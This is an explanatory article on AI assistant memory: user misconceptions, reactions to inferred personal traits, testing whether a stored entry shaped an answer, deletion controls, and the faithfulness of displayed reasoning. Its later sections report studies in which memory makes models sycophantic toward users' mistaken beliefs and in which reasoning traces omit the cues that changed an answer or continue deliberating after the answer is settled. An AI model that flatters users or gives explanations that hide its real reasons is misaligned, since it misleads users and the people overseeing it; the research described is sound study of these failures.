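| Le Chat memories (at launch, 2025) | Stored text | Short-lived information | Mistral said the system should skip them | Yes |
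| OpenClaw files (early 2026) | Stored text | Anything the agent has not written down | Depends on what the agent writes | Yes, in any text editor |

The table relies on the companies' descriptions for Claude, ChatGPT and Le Chat. Users of a hosted product can't check that the text on the memory page matches what is stored. OpenClaw's users can at least open the file that the agent reads.

### What people expect to find

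A memory page can't help someone who doesn't think to look for it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about memory in language models, using ChatGPT as the main example. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text and adding it to the model's input. The participants were 19 to 27 years old, and many were students. The researchers sorted their answers into recurring themes.

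Participants had very different ideas of what memory was. Some thought it lasted only as long as one chat window. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data, where other users might come across them. Another group, often with technical experience, described a process that selects and summarises points worth keeping, which is roughly what today's products do. Many, including some with technical backgrounds, admitted they didn't know.

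A person who believes that closing the window erases everything has no reason to open the memory page. One participant had switched memory on and never looked at the page for managing it. Others asked for much more than the products offered: a table of contents, a list of what the system had inferred, and a confidence figure for each inference. Claude's topics and Gemini's categories now come fairly close to the table of contents, but neither Anthropic nor Google mentions a confidence figure.

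Zhang and colleagues give no counts, so the study doesn't show how common each idea is. Some participants had never used a memory feature, so their answers partly describe what they imagined. The interviews do show that a technical background doesn't guarantee understanding. One participant who worked in AI research had no experience with the feature.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

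Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users in the United States a research tool with a kind of page that the companies do not say they offer. For Nora, it would show the possible illness as well as the diet, and link each to the messages it came from.

Participants explored the tool for about 15 minutes and picked one inference from each of six categories, including identity, relationships and goals. For each category, the tool then added the remaining inference it ranked as most sensitive. Participants rated every inference on five-point scales that included comfort, surprise and intrusiveness. Afterwards the researchers interviewed them and asked them to sketch who should have access to what.

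People were more curious than upset. The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, and one person compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 participants rated their comfort with at least one inference at 2 or lower. This probably overstates the discomfort a typical memory page would cause, because the researchers deliberately included the inferences likely to be most sensitive.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when those inferences also surprised them. The 23 intrusive inferences that were surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were not. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and exclaimed, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to be able to make it.

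This suggests that memory pages have a benefit besides letting people correct mistakes. Someone who has already read that an assistant has inferred they have an illness may be less disturbed when it suggests a recipe suited to that illness. The study didn't test this, since participants saw each inference for the first time. It also can't rule out that the surprising inferences were more uncomfortable for reasons other than surprise.

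Wrong inferences caused discomfort somewhat more often than accurate ones. Participants rated 22 inferences low on both accuracy and comfort, and 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. Comfort also depended on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose ads and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. A page that shows an inference without naming who receives it omits information that mattered a great deal to these participants.

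The sample was small, and participants rated their own familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average. They also had better evidence than users of ordinary products usually get. Monteiro and colleagues report that participants used the linked messages to tell whether the tool had misread the context or made something up, and to decide what to correct or restrict.

### What a careful reader can still miss

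A list of saved notes is usually short enough to read. The 65 people in the smaller study of donated ChatGPT data had about 32 entries each on average, and those in the larger study had about 16. The difficulty is that an assistant can combine entries. Among 32 entries there are

$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 496$$

possible pairs, and an inference may need three or four entries. Nobody checks a memory page by considering every combination. The suspicion about Nora's health is a modest example, because none of the three facts behind it reveals much alone.

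With a complete archive of their chats, a person still has to work out what a model might conclude from them. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had looked through his own chat logs before, but he said the tool's inferences showed him patterns he would have missed in the logs.

Vague wording can also leave people unsure what an entry means, even when they can read it. Willison's profile included the phrase "good interaction quality" without defining it, so it might have referred to his satisfaction, his politeness or how well the model had performed. Summaries are especially prone to this because one broad phrase can replace several specific statements. If Nora's summary described her as "interested in health", she would probably agree, but she could not tell whether the phrase stood for the gluten-free dinners or for a suspected illness.

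People may not foresee what a model could infer from even a precise statement. Monteiro and colleagues give the example that ChatGPT may infer a person's income from a question about holiday planning. They also cite earlier research in which people struggled to predict what a model could infer from their writing, and to reword it to prevent those inferences. An entry such as "often writes after midnight" looks trivial on a settings page, but it could suggest shift work, a new baby or insomnia. The model may not draw any of these conclusions until it writes an answer, in which case the page can't display them beforehand.

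### The case for plain text

Stored text is still the best thing to show people first, because a person who reads a memory entry sees the same words the model is given and doesn't need an expert or another model to interpret them.

Users are best placed to notice mistakes in what a system remembers about them, such as an entry that describes Nora's brother instead of Nora. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to tell the system that it was wrong and that she had asked about something only once. She could dispute the inference because it was written as a sentence she could read.

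Files have further advantages over a settings page. Nora could search a folder of Markdown files for "hospital", keep a copy and compare it with next month's version. The comparison would show her any sentence that the agent had changed without telling her, such as one that now described a planned trip as completed. She could also take the file to another assistant. Anthropic has an experimental feature that lets Claude users export their memory and import memories from other services.

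Willison valued ChatGPT's original notes because he could browse them whenever he liked and delete the ones that weren't helping his work. He found much of the later profile accurate, but he complained that it took this control away.

The main objection is that a readable file may give false reassurance. An agent can have a tidy MEMORY.md and still search old chats or open the user's email. Even if the file is stored on the user's own computer, an agent that uses a company's hosted model has to send that model any text it needs from the file. The file also doesn't record judgements that exist only in the model's activations. These objections are reasons not to treat the file as a complete account, but they don't justify hiding it.

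## Whether a stored belief shaped an answer, and whether editing it helps

Suppose Nora finds "eats gluten-free" on her memory page. She may wonder whether the entry is why the assistant keeps suggesting rice, and whether deleting it would make the assistant suggest pasta again. She can't tell from the page, because an entry can be stored for months without affecting an answer.

### Tracing one request

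When Nora asks, "What could I cook on Saturday?", her diet entry can shape the answer only if the product selects it and places it in the context window. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history for context only when it is likely to help. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler design, which they believe is common, that supplies every stored memory each time. Even an entry that reaches the context window makes no difference if the model would have suggested risotto without it.

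An entry can also affect an answer before the model starts to write. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use remembered details such as dietary preferences to refine a web search for restaurants. Nora would then get a list of places with gluten-free menus, and the reply might not mention her diet.

### What Sources and citations show

ChatGPT has listed some of the personal context behind its answers since May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model, introduced the feature as "memory sources". When ChatGPT personalises a response, a list called Sources may appear below it, which can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the item, the user can open, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant.

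OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor" behind a response. For example, it may show some of the most relevant past chats and leave out others that ChatGPT searched and used. So even if Nora's diet entry is missing from the list, it may still have influenced the answer.

When Claude refers to an earlier conversation, the user sees a link to it, and Claude's searches of old chats appear in the conversation as tool calls. Anthropic describes no equivalent for memory topics. If Claude leaves bread out of an answer because of a topic about Nora's diet, she may not see a citation.

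A trade-press analysis, VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered*, calls Sources "model-reported context" and warns that it may not match the retrieval logs that businesses keep. OpenAI does not explain how it compiles the Sources list, so this is VentureBeat's interpretation. Sources is an incomplete log if ordinary software copies the list from a record of what ChatGPT fetched, but if a model chooses what to show, it is closer to a memory summary, with the same risk of error.

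Even a complete list would only show what was in the model's context window. An entry on it may have made no difference to the answer.

### Measuring influence

A language model does not have one fixed answer to a question. It gives each possible answer $y$ some probability, which depends on the question $q$ and the set of entries $M$ in the context window. The influence of an entry $m$ is the change in those probabilities when someone removes it:

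$$I(m) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P(y \mid q, M) - P(y \mid q, M \setminus \{m\})\right|$$

The result is 0 if removing the entry changes nothing and 1 if the model's possible answers with and without it have nothing in common. Nobody can add up every possible text, so a tester picks one feature of the answer, such as whether it suggests a vegetarian dish. If $v(S)$ is the chance of that feature when the context window holds the entries $S$, the effect of removing $m$ is

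$$d(m) = v(M) - v(M \setminus \{m\})$$

A counterfactual test of whether a stored entry shaped an answer compares many answers generated with the entry to many generated without it. A single pair proves little, because the model might have given two different answers anyway. If an entry raises the chance that an answer has a given feature from 0.50 to 0.55, a tester needs roughly 1,500 answers with the entry and 1,500 without it to detect the difference reliably. A few dozen of each are enough to detect a large effect.

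Nora can run a crude version of this test in ChatGPT. A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" uses no memories, custom instructions or plugins. She could ask about Saturday's dinner several times there, then several times in temporary chats that use her memories but don't update them. A clear difference between the two sets of answers would show that something in her personal context affects them, but not which item.

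### When removing an entry changes nothing

Testing one entry at a time can miss an effect. Omar, another invented user, has two memory entries, "is vegetarian" and "doesn't eat meat or fish". When he asks for a dinner idea, the chance of a vegetarian suggestion is 0.95 if the context window contains at least one of them, and 0.20 if it contains neither.

Removing only "is vegetarian" leaves the chance at 0.95, so its measured effect is zero. The same is true of the other entry. A tester who removed the entries only one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they raise the chance by 0.75.

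The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a way to divide a joint effect among the things that produced it. The tester starts with no entries, adds them one at a time and credits each with the change it makes on arrival. The Shapley value is an entry's average credit over all possible orders. Omar's two entries have only two orders:

| Order | Credit for "is vegetarian" | Credit for "doesn't eat meat or fish" |
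|---|---|---|
| "is vegetarian" first | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| "doesn't eat meat or fish" first | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For $K$ entries, the general formula is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{m_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{m_i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the change from adding entry $m_i$ to the entries in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the entries in $S$ come before $m_i$ in a random order.

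Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, notes that only this division of credit among entries meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total effect. Entries that always contribute equally get equal credit, and an entry that never changes anything gets none. If a tester adds two outcome measures together, each entry's credit on the combined measure is the sum of its credits on the two.

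Omar's case has a harmful counterpart. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider two memories that do the same damage to an answer whether one or both are present. They prove that removing only one has no effect, while the Shapley value assigns half the damage to each. They then planted harmful entries in ten sets of long dialogues. Their method, which estimates Shapley values and hides the worst entries, found 85.9 percent of the planted entries. It restored a correct result in 82.3 percent of tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than testing entries one at a time.

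*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the Shapley value to the steps of an agent's failed run and describes another way such tests mislead. If a tester changes an early step and reruns everything after it, the later steps also vary by chance, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Removing a memory entry at the start of a long chat would presumably cause the same problem, which testers can avoid by comparing single replies to the same question with and without the entry.

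The figure of 0.375 needs careful reading, because no edit that Omar can make would change the chance of a vegetarian suggestion by that amount. Deleting one entry changes it by nothing, and deleting both lowers it by 0.75. The Shapley value is useful for finding entries that share an effect, but someone deciding what to delete also needs to know how the entries combine. Yang and colleagues measure this with an interaction term, which for Omar's entries is

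$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither}) = 0.95 - 0.95 - 0.95 + 0.20 = -0.75$$

A negative result means that the entries duplicate each other. A positive result means that they have a greater effect together than separately. Nora's diet and hospital appointment might produce a positive result if the feature were a mention of coeliac disease.

### What such tests cost

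An exact Shapley calculation requires the value of $v$ for every set of entries, and $K$ entries have $2^K$ sets. For 32 entries, about the average in the smaller study of donated ChatGPT data, that is more than four billion sets.

Testers therefore sample some of the possible orders. Yang and colleagues give a limit on the resulting error. With $L$ random orders, the probability that any entry's estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

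$$2K e^{-L\varepsilon^2/2}$$

To be 95 percent sure that all 32 estimates are within 0.1, a tester needs about 1,430 orderings of the entries. Each ordering requires a fresh answer after nearly every added entry, so explaining one answer takes around 45,000 new ones. The formula assumes the worst case, so fewer may be enough, but this is still far too much work for every dinner question. A company could do it for a sample of answers or for a disputed one.

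Behnam proves that a common kind of log can't show how much each stored entry helps, though logs seem easier to collect than other evidence. Such a log records which entries the product fetched and whether each answer succeeded. Suppose the product always fetches exactly two entries, and the chance of success is a baseline plus the value of each. Raising every entry's value by 0.1 and lowering the baseline by 0.2 leaves every prediction the same. Both sets of values therefore fit the log equally well, and a longer log wouldn't distinguish them.

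Varying the number of entries fixes this. For example, if there are four memories and the log contains each pair once, adding one answer that uses a single memory and another that uses three is enough to determine all four values. But entries that the product always fetches together still can't be separated, and this probably includes Omar's two, because they match the same questions.

Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none could be used to determine the value of any memory. Deliberately varying what the system fetched raised the share of values that could be determined from 0.1 to 79.7 percent on one collection of questions. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on that collection and rose by 2.7 on another benchmark. ChatGPT's logs may be more informative than the benchmarks, since ChatGPT doesn't look for context every time. A company that wants to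 know how a memory affects answers should still run tests with and without it, preferably on copies of old requests, because withholding a nut allergy from a live request would be dangerous.

### Memory and agreement with the user

Researchers have tested models with and without whole memory profiles to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and Penn State presented at a 2026 conference, drew its profiles from real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' own chatbot for the everyday questions they would normally ask one, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then had a language model condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

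The main test used ten stories of personal conflict from a Reddit forum. Readers there had judged each storyteller to be in the wrong, and each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered each question with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with the student's memory profile. Another model, GPT-4o, counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o's verdict matched the majority of three human judges 81.5 percent of the time.

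| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

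In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. One reason may be that only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The 45 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the profile and the instruction, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the content.

Some of the effect did not depend on information about the person. When the researchers filled the context window with unrelated conversations from a public dataset, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

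Political explanations gave a different result. Two of the models explained possible government policies on ten topics, with and without the student's conversations, and the student rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the conversations did not significantly change the ratings by itself. However, ratings rose with how accurately the model had inferred the student's politics, by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini for each point on a five-point accuracy scale. This is better evidence that a belief about a person shaped an answer, because the effect depended on the belief being right.

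Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial assistants because companies do not offer them through the interface that researchers use. A magazine summary, CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), could suggest otherwise, since it describes the study as comparing models "with and without memory enabled". The models also date from 2025. The newest, GPT 5.1, did not change significantly, but this isn't a sign that newer models have solved the problem.

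Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a large effect in its successor, GPT-5.2. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral question, and passed them through three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when given the full conversation, but 41.2 percent when given notes from Mem0, one of the three systems. On the science and medical questions, the figures were much lower, at 1.1 and 3.5 percent.

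The researchers attribute much of the increase to the systems' notes, which keep what the user said but often omit the assistant's objection. In the Mem0 tests on moral questions, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken view (43.7 percent) or criticised it (42.1 percent). It fell to 6.9 percent when the user conceded the point in the conversation.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. They found that memory's effect on a model's independence depends on the role the model plays, so memory doesn't always push models towards agreement.

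Entries can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a set of memories and a question from another area of life, such as a medical question to a model with memories about the user's schooling. In the median model, irrelevant memories distorted the answer in 53 percent of cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers had searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case if one answer in three went wrong. When they replaced the memories with others from different cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which indicates that the content of the entries, and not just the extra text, caused much of the distortion.

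Fetching fewer memories prevents some failures but also causes models to miss helpful memories. The same researchers tried including only memories whose wording was close enough to the question. At the strictest setting, irrelevant memories no longer distorted any answers, and failures due to sycophancy fell from 88 to 14 percent. But the models failed to use helpful memories in 97 percent of the cases that called for them, up from 20 percent.

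### Correcting, suppressing and deleting

A user like Nora can be more selective than a filter because she knows which entry is wrong. The available controls do different things, which their names don't always make clear.

| Action | What it does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an entry (ChatGPT, Claude) | Changes what the assistant remembers | The original statement in old chats or files |
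| "Don't mention this again" (ChatGPT) | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Delete a saved memory (ChatGPT) | Stops ChatGPT using that entry | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
| Delete a chat (ChatGPT, Claude) | Removes the conversation | A memory entry created from it |
| "Delete and turn off memory" (ChatGPT) | Deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off | Past chats |
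| Reset memory (Claude) | Permanently deletes all memories, including those of projects | Past chats |

Correcting an entry is the right choice when the assistant has misunderstood something. Nora could change "eats gluten-free" to "sometimes cooks gluten-free for her brother", which keeps the useful part. In Claude, the change applies to every later conversation. The result for users who concede a mistake suggests that memory systems give weight to a person's own correction. However, Bensal and colleagues tested corrections made before the system wrote its notes, not edits to existing ones.

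The "Don't mention this again" option doesn't delete anything. OpenAI says it changes how ChatGPT personalises answers, but an assistant can stop mentioning a belief and still act on it. For example, ChatGPT might drop the phrase "since you eat gluten-free" but keep suggesting rice. Nora couldn't tell this from the wording of the replies, so she would have to compare the suggested dishes with those from an unpersonalised chat.

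Deletion is harder than it looks because information exists in several places. To remove something from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't delete past conversations that used its content.

Deleting the chat alone may achieve little, because in both ChatGPT and Claude a memory entry can outlast the conversation that produced it. In Claude's older design, which is still used in Enterprise, deleting a conversation also removes it from the synthesis that Claude writes. In the newer design, a user who follows a citation to an old chat and deletes it may reasonably believe that Claude has forgotten the matter, even though the related topic is still in memory.

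A belief that the user deleted can also return without anyone restoring it. If the user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy organisation, found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back up. CJR gives no cause, but leftover copies are a plausible one. They would work like Omar's two entries. If he deletes "is vegetarian" but an old chat still contains the same information, ChatGPT can fetch that chat, and his dinner suggestions may stay the same.

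Deleting a memory can also do more than the user wants. Yang and colleagues stress that a memory that harms one answer can be essential to another, so their method hides it for a single question without deleting it. ChatGPT's option to mark a source as not relevant is the closest consumer equivalent, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the mark applies to similar questions later.

### A profile people could edit, with little effect

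The idea of letting people correct a written profile also exists in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or hotels. Most of these represent a user as a list of numbers. In 2024, Ramos and colleagues published a system that uses a paragraph of ordinary text instead. One language model reads a user's past reviews and writes a profile of their tastes. A second model reads the profile and a film's title, then predicts how the user would rate the film from 1 to 5. Users who disagree with their profile can rewrite it.

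Ramos and colleagues reported that this predicted ratings about as well as standard methods. On Amazon film reviews, its average error was 0.678 of a rating point, compared with 0.686 for a common method based on lists of numbers. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated the experiment with the original profiles and got a similar error of 0.687. They then asked whether editing a profile changes what the system recommends.

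The original profile described a user who liked romantic comedies. One edit added action scenes and fast-paced thrillers, and another replaced the whole text with a taste for crime and mystery. Each version was used to score 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime.

The action edit raised the predicted ratings by an average of 0.195 and the crime edit by 0.070, and neither rise was plausibly due to chance. But the ratings rose about equally for all three genres. Under the crime edit, crime films gained 0.086 and romances 0.059, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Crime films moved up by an average of 3.9 places out of 330, and their share of the top 50 went from 28 to 30 percent, so a person who had switched from romance to crime would have received nearly the same list.

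The reason becomes clearer if the predicted rating has three parts:

$$\hat{y}_{u,i} = a_u + b_i + c_{u,i}$$

Here $a_u$ depends only on the user's profile, $b_i$ only on the film, and $c_{u,i}$ on how well the two match. Changing $a_u$ changes every film's predicted rating by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Only $c_{u,i}$ can move crime films above romances for one person and not for another. Mamie and van den Bergh found that the profile alone accounted for 48.5 percent of the variation in predicted ratings and the match for 16.1 percent. When the model received film titles without descriptions, the match accounted for 4.1 percent.

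To check whether the edited text had failed to change the model's picture of the user, the researchers used steering, which changes the model's activations directly, along the direction that separates crime fans from romance fans. A probe's estimate that the user preferred crime rose from 0.064 to 1.000. The average rating of crime films fell very slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average position in the ranking moved by no more than 0.2 places. The change in the probe's estimate is not very impressive, because the researchers had added the same difference that the probe measures, but it makes it more striking how little the ranking changed.

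Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. The model learned to predict ratings from films that people had chosen to watch and review, so its training data rarely paired people with films they would never pick. It could do well by learning which people give high ratings and which films receive them, without learning who likes what. In a further test, the researchers hid one film a person had liked among 99 the person had never rated. The profile model with descriptions ranked it no better than chance. A standard method trained to rank films rather than predict ratings placed it above about 81 percent of the others.

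This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers have not yet tested it properly by training the profile model to rank films. They still conclude that users can steer predictions by editing the profile, but their results support only their earlier, narrower claim that an edit changes "how generously" the system models a person.

The result may not carry over to chat assistants, which companies train to follow written instructions and use details in the context window, not to predict a single rating. The recommender's code also uses GPT-2 by default, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. In chat assistants, the content of a memory entry can clearly change a specific answer. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of relevant memories in only 2 percent of cases. When Bensal and colleagues stored accurate statements from the user, models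 that had first answered a moral question wrongly switched to the right answer 72 to 87 percent of the time.

Some effects of memory may still resemble the recommender's $a_u$. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user still made several models more agreeable. Rewriting an entry would not remove such an effect, because the effect doesn't depend on what the entry says.

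Nora can check whether her correction worked by asking the assistant for two dinner menus, one for herself and one for her brother. If the assistant is using the new entry, it should include bread in hers again but not in his.

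## Whether the displayed reasoning explains the answer

Nora could learn whether a memory entry affects an answer by asking the same question many times with and without it, but few people will do this. ChatGPT's Sources list shows stored items but doesn't explain the answer. Reading the assistant's displayed reasoning would be quicker, but it would help only if it contained the real reasons for the answer.

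### Three texts that look like reasons

Suppose Nora asks what to cook on Saturday, and the assistant suggests plain rice with chicken. Up to three texts may look like an explanation of that suggestion. The wording in the table is invented.

| Text | When it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer | "Gluten-free. Hospital on Thursday, so she may be unwell. Keep it easy to digest. Rice and chicken." |
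| Reasoning summary | In place of the trace | "Looking for a simple gluten-free dinner" |
| Later explanation | After the answer, if Nora asks why | "I chose rice because it's quick and cheap" |

The model has the reasoning trace in its context window while it writes the answer, so the trace can affect what it suggests. The reasoning summary has no such effect because it exists only for the reader. The explanation can't have affected the suggestion either, since the model wrote it afterwards.

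In this example, the trace contains an inferred belief about Nora's health. The summary omits that belief, and the later explanation gives price as the reason. If Nora sees only the summary, she can't tell whether the model never considered her health or the summary left it out.

AI companies limit what developers can display in products built on their models. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude 4 models returned a summary of the full reasoning. For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic omits the reasoning text by default, and developers have to request a summary. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns the reasoning as a block with an empty text field. An app built on Claude may therefore show no reasoning because its developer left the default in place.

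OpenAI also withholds the full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that the models it hosts do not offer the trace through one of its main developer interfaces. Developers can request a summary, but this can fail too. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that made one summary setting return nothing for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a missing summary doesn't mean that the model answered without reasoning.

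These rules cover the developer interfaces, but the companies' own apps may display something different. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found that the full reasoning of commercial models is more detailed than the summaries providers show.

Users can read the whole trace if they run an open-weight model, which anyone may download. For example, OpenAI recommends a convention for its open-weight gpt-oss that returns the trace unless a developer excludes it. Researchers also need the full trace, so they run most of their tests on open models, many much smaller than the assistants most people use.

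### The planted-cue test

Faithfulness is how far an explanation names the factors that in fact produced the answer. The standard test plants one such factor and then looks for it in the reasoning:

1. The tester asks a model a question, usually multiple-choice, and records the answer.
2. The tester asks again, adding a cue that points to a particular option, such as "A Stanford professor guessed B".
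3. The tester keeps the cases in which the answer changes to the option in the cue.
4. In those cases, a person or another model checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence.

The result is a rate:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all answers that changed to the cue's option}}$$

In Nora's case, the cue could be the hospital appointment. If the assistant suggests plain rice when the appointment is included and pizza when it is left out, a faithful trace should mention the appointment.

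Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One cue was a set of example questions in which the right option was always A. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task, and the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned them. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested newer models that reason before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

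More recent figures are higher. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, planted hints in difficult science questions and had four language models judge the traces. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acknowledged that influence 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The gap between these results and those from 2025 suggests that no single rate describes how often AI systems explain themselves honestly. It doesn't establish progress, because the models, the hints and the judging all differ.

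The rate can also mislead because a model may change its answer by chance. If 200 answers change to the cue's option and 90 of the traces acknowledge the cue, the rate is 45 percent. But if 50 of those answers would have changed anyway, the cue caused only 150 changes, and the same 90 acknowledgements amount to 60 percent.

A larger limitation is that the test covers only the cue that someone planted. In Nora's real conversations nobody knows in advance which detail to look for. Jia and colleagues therefore set out three general requirements, for a prompt $P$, a reasoning trace $C$ and an answer $A$:

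- The trace is sufficient if someone who reads it can predict the answer. In symbols, the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- It is complete if the prompt would tell that reader almost nothing more about the answer, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

The reasoning "Gluten-free, so rice and chicken" would be sufficient, since a reader could predict the dish from it. It would be incomplete if the model had also avoided spicy food because of the hospital appointment. The cue test checks completeness for one planted item.

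Nora could judge sufficiency by reading the trace, but to judge necessity she would have to alter it, which no consumer product lets her do. Automatic measures are not yet a dependable substitute. One of the paper's measures of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order from the judges.

### Steps that matter and steps that look important

Even a complete reasoning trace can mislead a reader about which parts mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important. However, the remark about the setup did not change the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the check on point A uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from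 about 52 to about 94 percent.

To measure this, the researchers cut a trace at each step and let the model finish it 50 times from there. The share of continuations that reach the original final answer estimates the chance at that point. The importance of a step $a_t$, given everything before it, $s_t$, is the change it makes:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid s_t, a_t) - \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid s_t)$$

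A step counted as consequential if it was at least 95 percent certain to have moved the chance by more than 10 points in either direction. Such steps were relatively rare in the data, which came from small Qwen3 models giving ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems.

The researchers then gave the traces to language models and asked them to identify the consequential steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a baseline that used only the frequency of such steps, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model specifically for this task helped considerably when the trace ended in a wrong answer, but much less when the answer was right.

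The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show how well a human reader would do. A casual reader is unlikely to do better, though, because with its thinking mode on, the smallest model wrote hundreds of steps per problem and sometimes more than a thousand.

A step with no measured importance may still be necessary, because each of the 50 continuations contains new reasoning and the measure doesn't test whether the model needs that reasoning. Suppose a model never makes a mistake when adding a column of figures. Its chance of reaching the right total is 100 percent from the start, so no single addition raises that chance, yet the model couldn't reach the total without adding.

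This affects one of the paper's main conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of responses whose chance of ending correctly stayed above 50 percent at every step rose from 24 to 61 percent. Du and colleagues take the increase to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. It could also mean that the model had become more reliable at working through the steps.

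Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked more directly at when a model settles on its answer. At each step they used the model's activations to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this passed 0.3. They then checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{steps where the model is committed and the answer has appeared, or neither}}{\text{all steps}}$$

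Agreement averaged 61.9 percent across nine open models and seven sets of problems. It ranged from 4 percent for one model on planning problems to 92 percent for another on knowledge questions, and depended far more on the problems than on the model.

The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches by type. In 58.0 percent, the estimated probability had stopped changing, but the model kept writing text that looked like deliberation. They call these steps "confabulated", though they stress that the word describes a timing pattern. Replacing the text of these steps with other material lowered the accuracy of the final answers by only 0.2 percentage points. This is the study's best evidence that much of the text did not affect the answer. The finding that the model's answer never changed during these steps is less informative, because the researchers had defined the steps by how little the probability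 changed.

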